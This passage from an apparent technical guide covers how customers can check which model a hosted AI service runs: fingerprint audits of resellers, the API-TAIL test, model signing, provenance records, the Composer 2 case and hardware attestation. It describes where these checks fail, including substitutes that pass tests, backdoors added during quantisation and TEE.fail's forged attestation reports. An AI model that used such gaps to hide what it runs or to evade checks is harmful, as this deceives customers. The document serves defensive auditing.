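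They audited three of the services between September and December 2025, checking eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a few crafted questions and measures how far the answers are from those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints gave answers closest to those of a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance. Two services advertised GPT-5, but the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, and its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B.

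The fingerprints can be wrong. On six test endpoints where Zhang and colleagues knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, a 3% error rate would predict about one failure, so mistakes alone can't explain eleven. At least two of the eleven are still doubtful, because the closest match was a larger version of the advertised model (GPT-4o for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 for GPT-5 mini), which a host trying to save money has no reason to run. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match is evidence of which model ran but not proof, and that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended. They also do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

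The most worrying result for a hospital came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but on questions from the US medical licensing exam, each reseller's endpoint scored about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply cut, which would save money and leave its style unchanged. If so, the weights were genuine but the resellers had changed the configuration. A customer who relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a tool that got most of the medical questions wrong.

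Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues also found no relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Why honest hosts also differ

All these tests compare the host with a reference copy run in one particular way, but honest hosts run the same weights in many ways. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, settings and chip constant and changed only the serving software. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model scored 78.47% with the reference software and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular alternative. This 16.6-point gap was the largest in their main experiments, and when they repeated the comparison on a different chip, the gap between packages reached 17.2 points. For another model on the same problems, the scores from six software packages were within a tenth of a point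 of each other. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to default settings that vary between packages and to small rounding errors that accumulate. One changed token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

Hosts also choose the temperature, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add a default system prompt, often without documenting these settings. A test that compares a service with one reference configuration therefore wrongly flags an honest host's change of settings as a model substitution. *CertClaim* (2026) points out this problem in several recent methods.

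The fairer null hypothesis is that *some* legitimate configuration explains the answers:

H₀: there is a configuration c in C such that Q = P_c,

where C is the set of configurations the tester is willing to accept and P_c is the genuine model run under configuration c. Statisticians call this a composite null. Gao and colleagues used a small one, in which C contained Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision and an endpoint failed only if it differed from both.

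A large set C of accepted configurations protects honest hosts, but also a dishonest host whose cheaper service looks like one of those configurations. If C includes 4-bit weights, the test in effect allows every host to use them. No statistical method can decide whether that is acceptable, so the customer and the host would have to settle it in their contract.

### API-TAIL step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed for a composite null. The test is based on the idea that an honest host's settings shift all its answers together, while a host that mixes in another model produces a few answers that look very odd. The researchers work at TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed the method and ran the evaluation.

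The first step scores how surprising each answer is. The tester runs the claimed model on its own machine, feeds it the prompt and the host's answer, and records the probability the model gives each token in the answer. A token's surprisal is the negative natural log of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. For example, after "a small", the scan tool from earlier might give "nodule" a probability of 0.90, "scar" 0.08 and "opacity" 0.02. Their surprisals are 0.11, 2.53 and 3.91. If the token were sampled from these probabilities, the average surprisal at this position would be 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.83.

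API-TAIL adds these up over the whole answer and standardises the result:

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model expects there, and σₜ² is its variance. For an answer consisting of that single word, "nodule" would score about −0.3, "scar" about 2.6 and "opacity" about 4.3. Text that the claimed model wrote should average zero.

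The second step adjusts for the host's temperature, because a higher temperature than the tester assumed makes every answer look slightly too surprising. API-TAIL tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. A few answers from another model barely affect this choice. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers moved the chosen temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

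Third, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. Under a normal distribution, about 1 answer in 740 would do so by chance, or fewer than one in a batch of 200.

Finally, to set the threshold for that count, the tester generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including various temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and reduced precision. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that an honest host would exceed in only 5% of audits, then uses the largest of these as the threshold. The thresholds were between 5 and 8, far above what a normal distribution would predict, because repetition penalties and system prompts leave odd answers that changing the temperature cannot remove.

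Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, which served Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. They used answers of at most 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. The power figures below are for a host that answers 10% of 200 requests with a model closely related to the advertised one, an earlier release for Qwen and a cheaper model from the same family for Gemma.

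| Advertised model and answers | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power at 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 6.9% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer type. Under the same composite null, Gao and colleagues' MMD test, as Mei and colleagues adapted it, had no power on the short answers. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

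API-TAIL failed in one setting, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, run on the developer's own platform with default settings and long answers. The test's power was zero at 10% substitution, with either 200 or 400 requests, and only 7% at 25% substitution. The same older model from a different provider gave the 69% in the table. The test's power therefore depends on how the substitute is run as well as which model it is, and the tester knows neither.

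The test also flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits on short answers when Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of the set of legitimate configurations. Their earlier measurements had suggested that the developer applies such a penalty. Another host openly adds its own system prompt to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of short audits and 99% of long ones. Mei and colleagues had set that endpoint aside as a special case, along with nine others.

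Three of those special cases ran Qwen with 4-bit weights, and API-TAIL passed them almost every time because its legitimate configurations included 4-bit weights. A customer whose contract promises full precision would need a different test.

These figures come from the company that built the method. It classified the 26 endpoints as honest based on what the providers said and a short check of their settings. The researchers also made the mixtures themselves, generating the genuine share of the answers on their own machines, and a real dishonest host might blend the two models in a way that is harder to detect.

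When few hosts cheat, even a good test can flag more honest hosts than cheating ones. Suppose 5 of 100 hosts cheat, and a customer runs a test with 70% power and a 5% false-alarm rate on all of them. It will flag three or four of the cheating hosts and about five honest ones. Repeating the test would clear the honest hosts flagged by chance, but those flagged because of unusual settings would fail again.

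### Where the reference comes from

API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model, so it works only for open-weight models. Customers of closed models usually use the developer's own API as the reference instead. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this to check resellers in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. The researchers repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a fixed list. Models have strong and distinctive preferences, so the frequencies of their picks work as a fingerprint.

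The tester asks five such questions 1,000 times each through the official API and stores the results. It then asks the reseller each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ, to compare the answer frequencies. On the four models in the cost study, this detected a complete model swap more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Changed settings alone can still make an honest reseller fail, and the tester cannot tell a new model from a hidden prompt or an added search tool.

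Comparing a reseller's model with the developer's own API works because the reseller and the developer are different organisations. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), which fingerprints models from single-token answers, requires the tester to have access to a deployment it trusts, such as the vendor's own API. If the developer is also the host, the trusted deployment and the one being tested are the same service. The customer can still save answers and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. That would reveal a change, such as the rerouting of some Claude Fable 5 requests to an older model, but it can't show whether the saved answers came from the advertised model.

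A developer can make its hosted model easier to verify by cooperating with an auditor. Many services now show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a signature in that summary. A trusted auditor gets access to each genuine model and uses a secret key to assign it its own set of words, about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small adapter that nudges the model towards those words when it writes summaries. To check the model later, the auditor needs only the published summary and the key. It counts the words from the model's set and checks whether there are as many as expected.

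On four small models, the method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a 1% false alarm rate. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference. Translating the summary into another language and back cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A substitute trained to imitate the genuine model's summaries passed as genuine up to 63% of the time. The method covers only the summary, so a host could use the genuine model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer, and the signature would still be valid.

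The auditor needs the provider's cooperation for all of this, and for stronger methods too. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that a customer acting alone cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. The tests a customer can run alone are statistical, and they need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model. The hospital's scan tool is closed, so the hospital would have to get its copy from the integrator that built the tool, and a customer of any other closed model has to ask the developer whose claim it wants to check.

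## Signed models and records of where they came from

Anyone who downloads a reference copy of a model needs to know that it is genuine. Publishers can show this by signing the model's files, and they can also sign statements about its training data, base model and test results.

### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free signing tool and set out its file format in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers everything in the package.

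Suppose the integrator is about to release its scan tool. The package contains two weight files, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a configuration file that sets how to scale the brightness of scans. The signing program first computes a hash of each file. Hashing the files separately lets a computer work on several at once and lets a customer check only the files they need.

The program then writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest. If each file had its own signature instead, somebody could combine the new weights with last year's configuration file. Every signature would be valid, but the tool would scale the brightness wrongly.

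Next, the integrator signs the manifest. It can use a private key that it keeps for years and a certificate from a trusted authority confirming who owns the key. Anyone who steals that key can sign files in the integrator's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system proves its identity through an account with a provider such as Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

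Sigstore also enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit without detection. Customers can check the signature even after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The integrator can also search the log for signatures it did not authorise, such as one by an employee who tried to release a model in the company's name. Someone at the integrator has to monitor the log, because it does not block such a release.

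Before loading the model, the host tells the tool whose signature it expects. The tool checks that the certificate names that signer and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files on the host's disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any file doesn't match, the whole model fails the check. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that customers run these checks right after downloading the model and again just before loading the weights into memory, since somebody could replace a file in between.

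The host has to specify which signer it expects. Almost anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a model signed by a stranger can pass all the mathematical checks.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted the same signing format.

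NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which customers check against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that file, but customers rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the model properly from Meta. NVIDIA tells customers to download the certificate from the catalogue's own service. An intruder who controlled that service could in principle replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful customer would get the certificate once by another route and keep it.

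Signature checking lags behind model signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that hosts still have to check signatures by hand when they download models to serve. A newer Sigstore program automates this check for Kubernetes, which many hosts use to run programs across many machines, but Sigstore describes the program as an early version.

Many people who run open-weight models on their own computers load a quantised copy, usually made by a third party, instead of the signed file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly from the full-precision weights, partly because the file format has no field for the compiler and processor that produced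 the copy.

Those details matter because computers round differently. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the computer rounds only at the end, because the exact product is 1.0201, but zero if it first rounds the product to 1.02. Differences this small can change the scale that the quantising program picks for a block of weights, so two honest people can produce different files from the same model.

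Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild the files of four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information alone reproduced none of the four 4-bit files. Once they supplied two missing details, the compiler's rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Fixing the rounding setting raised the model's error on a standard text-prediction measure by 0.06%, which was within the noise. Publishers could therefore make most such copies checkable with little loss of accuracy. Until they do, a third party can hide a backdoor while quantising a model and still give the result a valid signature.

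### Statements about data, training and tests

CoSAI divides signed statements into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a signer to a particular file, a provenance claim describes how the file was produced and from what inputs, and a property claim gives information about the model, such as a test score. Each statement identifies the model by its hash. If the model is updated after a signed acceptance test, its hash will no longer match the one in the statement, which shows that the test is out of date.

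An AI bill of materials lists some of this information in a form that software can read. It names the model, its supplier, licence, datasets and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to produce these lists from the public pages of 97,940 models (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*). The tool also scored each list for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100.

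About 73% of the lists named a licence, 39% a dataset and 17% any technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. No list stated the model's intended use. This probably reflects what the tool collects as well as what publishers write, so the scores are a rough guide to the publishers' own records.

A complete list can still be false. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that the two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's history without cryptographic verification. A signature on the list would at least show who was responsible for it.

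Verifiable credentials help when the integrator's claims are not enough. A credential is a signed statement that one organisation issues to a second, which shows it to a third. The third can check the signature without contacting the issuer, though it should also check that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential.

If the hospital required a credential from each clinic, the integrator that claimed to have data from nine clinics but had used data from two clinics and a website could produce only two credentials. But an integrator that named the two clinics and didn't mention the website would pass, because credentials don't show whether other data was used.

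### A hospital's signing policy

A policy states which signed statements the hospital requires and whose signature it accepts on each. The policy for version 4.2 of the scan tool might read as follows.

| Required statement | Accepted signer | If missing or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| These files are version 4.2 | The integrator's release system | The tool does not start |
| The tool was built from this base model and these datasets | The integrator | The purchasing team does not approve it |
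| The clinic had permission to share its scans | Each clinic named in the record | The purchasing team does not approve it |
| The tool found at least 90% of nodules on thick-slice scans | The hospital's radiology department or a named laboratory | Radiologists work without it |

The policy accepts only the release system's signature on the first statement, so an employee of the integrator cannot approve a version from a personal account. It does not accept the integrator's signature on the test result, because the hospital wants someone who did not build the tool to sign it.

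Software can enforce the first row. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a setup in which an administrator specifies the accepted signer and the model's location, and a program that needs the model starts only if the check succeeds. Programs that the administrator hasn't labelled for the check start without it.

The hospital can run this check itself if it has the tool on its own machines. Otherwise the host holds the weights, and the hospital must trust the host to run the check.

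### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer approved. This protects the hospital against a download site that alters a model, as long as somebody checks the signature.

The signer may still have approved a bad file. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the US software company was building it, and the company then signed the update and sent it to customers. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. Neither signature helps if the developer itself planted a backdoor.

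A signed statement can be false or misleading. CoSAI proposes that customers stop trusting a signer they catch lying, but this works only if somebody finds out. Even an honest statement may not apply to the customer's own case. A signature on Epic's accuracy figures would not have made them hold at Michigan. CoSAI goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature makes it harder for a producer to deny that it released a faulty model.

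A signature also does not show what a remote host is running, since the host can check the integrator's file and then serve another model. Some chips can sign a report of what they loaded, which partly solves this problem. Signing each answer and tying it to a model version would help further, but Sharif found no production system that does this.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the improvement to additional training but does not name Kimi K2.5.

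Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that an outside developer intercepted Cursor's network traffic within hours of the launch and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and says the company chose it after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge and other tests.

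Cursor had the right to use the model through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. About a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Kimi's licence requires products with more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had not complied at first. Some business and government customers also want to know whether a product depends on a Chinese model.

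Moonshot's signature on Kimi K2.5 would not have revealed that Composer 2 was built on it, because Cursor's training changed the weights and the file hashes no longer matched. Customers needed a statement signed by Cursor that named the base model. If Cursor had declined to provide one, a customer whose policy required it would have noticed before buying. If Cursor had signed a false statement, the customer would have had proof of who made it. Without such a record, the discovery depended on an oversight, at least by VentureBeat's account. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model but not at first in Composer 2, where it soon blocked it as well.

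When no record exists, a test can sometimes infer a model's ancestry, because a fine-tuned model tends to keep some of its parent's behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether the answers of a suspected parent and child agree more often than those of unrelated models. The method needs only the ability to send prompts. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of those it flagged as descendants were descendants, and it found 80–90% of all the descendants. The largest model tested had about 4 billion weights, compared with roughly a trillion in Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's training was unusually extensive, so the test might do worse on a model like Composer 2.

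## Hardware that reports what it is running

Some processors can give a remote customer evidence of what a host has started, which a signature on the model's files cannot do. The processor runs a program in an isolated part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and uses a key that the chip maker built into the chip to sign a report of what it loaded there. Remote attestation is the process by which someone elsewhere obtains and checks that report.

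On current servers the isolated part is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never holds. Intel and AMD make processors that do this, and NVIDIA's recent graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic, extend the protection to their own memory. The security technologist Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this protection is attractive because one organisation runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as protecting data and computations even from an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the machine.

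### One attestation, step by step

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard roles. Besides the verifier and the relying party, there is an attester, the machine that supplies evidence about itself. For the scan tool, the attester is the host's server and the relying party is the hospital. The verifier could be a service run by the hospital, the integrator or the chip maker.

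As the protected machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software it loads and folds the hash into a running value:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value is the measurement. If the host changes one setting in the start-up files, or loads the same files in a different order, the measurement changes.

The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together and returns the signed report. Without the nonce, the host could save a good report on Monday, load a cheaper model on Tuesday and send Monday's report to anyone who asked.

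To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's public key up to the chip maker's root key, which it already has. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurement with an approved value, such as the one the integrator published for version 4.2 of the tool. If everything matches, the hospital learns that a genuine chip started the approved software.

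The GPU needs a separate check. Each time it starts, it creates a new signing key and signs that key with a permanent one that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. The verifier checks this chain, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads NVIDIA's list of correct values for the driver and firmware. A match shows that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode with the expected driver and firmware. This check doesn't cover the model, so the main processor's evidence has to include it.

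Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system in which the software that the processor measures contains the hashes of the model's weight files. The software compares the files with those hashes before loading them. The comparison fails if the host swaps the weights, and editing the hashes to match would change the measurement. Users still rely on the measured software to check the GPU for them.

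Attestation is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, although their verifier ran on the same server and skipped a few checks that it could not yet perform on their hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

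A machine checked only at start-up can still be tampered with afterwards. Schambach and colleagues point out that the administrator of a host's cluster can enter a protected machine while it is running, using an ordinary management command, and read the data inside. Their system therefore measures the AI program separately and gives it decryption keys only after a further check, which took about 0.015 seconds. It also disables the tools for copying the machine's memory.

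### Reaching the machine that sent the report

A valid report shows that some genuine chip started the approved software. The hospital also needs to know that its scans are going to that chip. Engineers try to ensure this by tying the report to the encrypted connection, so that only the machine that produced the report can read the scans.

In July 2026 researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that this can fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that they tested seven ways of tying the two together. With all seven, a user could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one. The problem affected real products, including the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

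A related problem arises in Shiina and colleagues' system, which logs each time a user's data leaves the protected machine so that the user can inspect the log later. A dishonest provider could run two copies of the log service, record the disclosures in one and show the user the other. Both copies would pass attestation because both run the approved software. To prevent this, each log generates its own key pair and uses the public key as its unique name, and the AI service reports which log it writes to.

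### Keys that only an approved program receives

The developer also has reason to check the host's machines. They hold the fine-tuned weights, which contain the developer's work, and the developer may never have dealt with the host. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only until the program starts, because the program needs readable weights to run.

Key release deals with this by making the decryption key depend on attestation. The integrator encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and leaves the key with a key-release service. When the host starts the tool, the service acts as verifier. If the measurement is on the approved list, the service sends the key into the protected machine, and the host's staff never see it. If the host has altered the program, it gets no key and can't decrypt the weights.

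The Weight Custody Manifest, an open draft format, records the conditions for release. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements, and both the model's builder and the key's custodian sign it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). The developer in the scan example could require such a manifest in its licence and insist on approving every serving program on the list.

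The service issues a new challenge for each request and can require evidence from the GPU as well as the main processor. It locks the model key so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can open it. This is meant to stop anyone from passing off another machine's report as their own. The program must also renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the program must stop serving the model and erase the key.

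In the public demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no protected hardware and no model. The test shows that the decision rule works, but it does not show whether the sealed delivery of the key would withstand a relay attack like the one Sardar's group studied.

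NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what the others trust it to do. The table below applies its main entries to the scan tool.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (developer or integrator) | Weights, serving program, approved measurements | Defining the approved program | The hospital's stored data and the host's logs |
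| Data owner (hospital) | Who may use the tool and what it may record | Deciding which data may enter | Readable weights and model keys |
| Platform operator (host) | Machines, network, storage and monitoring | Keeping the service running | Readable weights, model keys and working memory |
| Supplier of the protection software | Isolation and attestation software | Making that software correct and repairing it | Readable weights and patients' data |
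| Key-release authority | Approved values and release rules | Applying the rules and keeping audit records | Running the host's machines |

The table doesn't list the chipmakers, although every check ultimately relies on one of their keys. The key-release authority is another organisation to trust, and NVIDIA warns that the scheme doesn't protect against a compromised administrator there. It also doesn't protect against a malicious program from the model provider. The Agentic AI Foundation says that an approved measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, attestation will still confirm that the approved program is running.

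### What the hospital can learn

The hospital can use the same report to check that the host is serving version 4.2. It needs the measurement, the value the integrator signed for that version and a trustworthy verifier. If the measured files include the configuration, the check covers that too. This would help detect resellers that cut back a model's reasoning, as some are suspected of doing with Gemini, because changing a measured setting would change the measurement.

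A measurement is only a string of characters, so the hospital still has to find out what the approved program does. NVIDIA suggests that the parties usually agree on signed files, network rules and logging rules without reading one another's code, and that hospitals and others with regulated data may want a source review or an outside audit. Shiina and colleagues also leave this check to the users' own code review or a third-party auditor.

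*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September that none of the four large providers it examined exposed GPU attestation through its API. Some specialised services go further. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected machine and publishes the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. For now, a hospital that wants attestation would have to choose a host that offers it.

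### Cost, and how many GPUs one protected system can span

Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 and measured a 35% to 63% loss in throughput, the number of tokens produced per second. Allen and colleagues cite a loss of under 7% for a Llama model of the same size. The difference is probably due to the workload. Schambach and colleagues used short requests and answers, and their largest loss came when the GPU handled one request at a time.

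Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they ran each test on the same server with protection on and off. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slowed, and the slowdown came from communication. Protection raised the time the main processor took to launch each piece of work on the GPU from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, generating the next token for eight requests took about 185 launches, so protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it.

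Software can remove most of this slowdown by bundling many launches into one and copying results in the background. On a single B200 GPU, an 8-billion-weight model lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with a standard serving package. With the changes, a 72-billion-weight model typically lost about 1%.

| Test | Hardware | Model size (weights) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | 35–63% |
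| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | One B200 | 72 billion | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |
| NVIDIA, modified software | B300 system | 397 billion | 1–7.5% |

The 3% figure is for long answers. When Asad and Grunseid kept the prompt at 1,024 tokens and cut the answer from 2,048 tokens to 256, the loss rose from about 1% to 14%. A draft scan report is short, so the loss for the hospital's tool might be closer to 14%. Training on eight GPUs had a loss of 10% to 13%.

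The protection can now cover several GPUs working together within one server, which is ample for a scan tool. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 generations encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs in one machine, and Asad and Grunseid ran models across four and eight of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) states that the protection cannot cover several GPUs, but that statement relies on an earlier paper and describes the older H100 generation.

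Protecting a workload that spans several servers is harder. On the B200 system, protected mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through both machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* listed Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the clouds adopting it. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, NVIDIA speakers still described attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system as a challenge. The largest training runs use far more chips than any of these tests.

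### Signed facts about a model

A protected program can do more than serve answers. It can test a model and sign the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, wrote programs that run inside a TEE and measure one property each, such as the make-up of a training set, the fact that a given dataset and settings produced a given model, or the model's accuracy and fairness on a test set. For accuracy, the signed statement has the form

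Sign("accuracy", h(model), h(test set), score),

where h is a hash. A similar statement ties one answer to the model and the input that produced it:

Sign("answer", h(model), h(input), h(output)).

Both statements contain h(model), so the hospital can link them. If the integrator's tool scored 90% on a set of test scans, and the answer statement for this morning's draft contains the same model hash, then the model that scored 90% wrote the draft. A radiology society could also certify that the test scans, identified by their own hash, are a sensible test. The hospital never needs to see the weights or the test scans.

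Attestation added little time to long tasks, at most 0.32% for a training run and 0.35% for an accuracy test. For single answers, the overhead ranged from 39% to 3,955%, because the hardware signature takes 23 to 32 milliseconds and some of the models answered in less than one. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once at start-up and using it to sign each answer. They report that this reduces the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%, but their own timings give 17% to 117%. Most of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the model file again for every answer, which a host could do once when loading the model.

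The largest model in these tests had under 15 million weights and ran on an ordinary processor, so the figures are weak evidence about a modern language model on GPUs. The method also certifies only that a computation took place. Epic's accuracy figures would have passed, since Epic could have run its test correctly using its own definition of sepsis. Attested training could help against the backdoor that a trainer hides in its choice of random numbers, provided the measured program generates those numbers itself and somebody has reviewed that program.

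Bicakci proposes a fuller use, not yet deployed, in which a public agency scores grant applications with an AI model's help. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please them, but a rejected applicant should still be able to appeal. The agency first records a commitment to the approved model, rules and prompt in a public log. It then hashes each application as it arrives, converts it to plain text, hashes that version and passes it to a protected machine.

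The machine scores the text and signs a bundle containing the scores, the time, the measurement, the attestation report, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input and the output. An appeal board can later confirm that the approved model and rules scored this application and that nobody changed the score afterwards. A hospital could keep such a bundle with each draft report, so that if a report missed a nodule, the hospital would know which model version wrote it.

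The cleaning step happens outside the protected machine, so an auditor who wants to rule out a dropped paragraph has to repeat the cleaning on the original file. Bicakci would rather have a regulator or other independent body keep the list of approved versions, because an agency that keeps its own list can approve whatever it likes. The bundle also doesn't show that the scoring was fair.

### When the host owns the building

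In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the current protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Someone with physical access to a server can extract secret keys and use them to forge attestation reports. Schneier calls the attack cheap and simple. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also breaks GPU attestation, which relies on the main processor's protected machine. With forged reports, a host could serve a smaller model while appearing to run the approved one, or obtain the key to the developer's weights.

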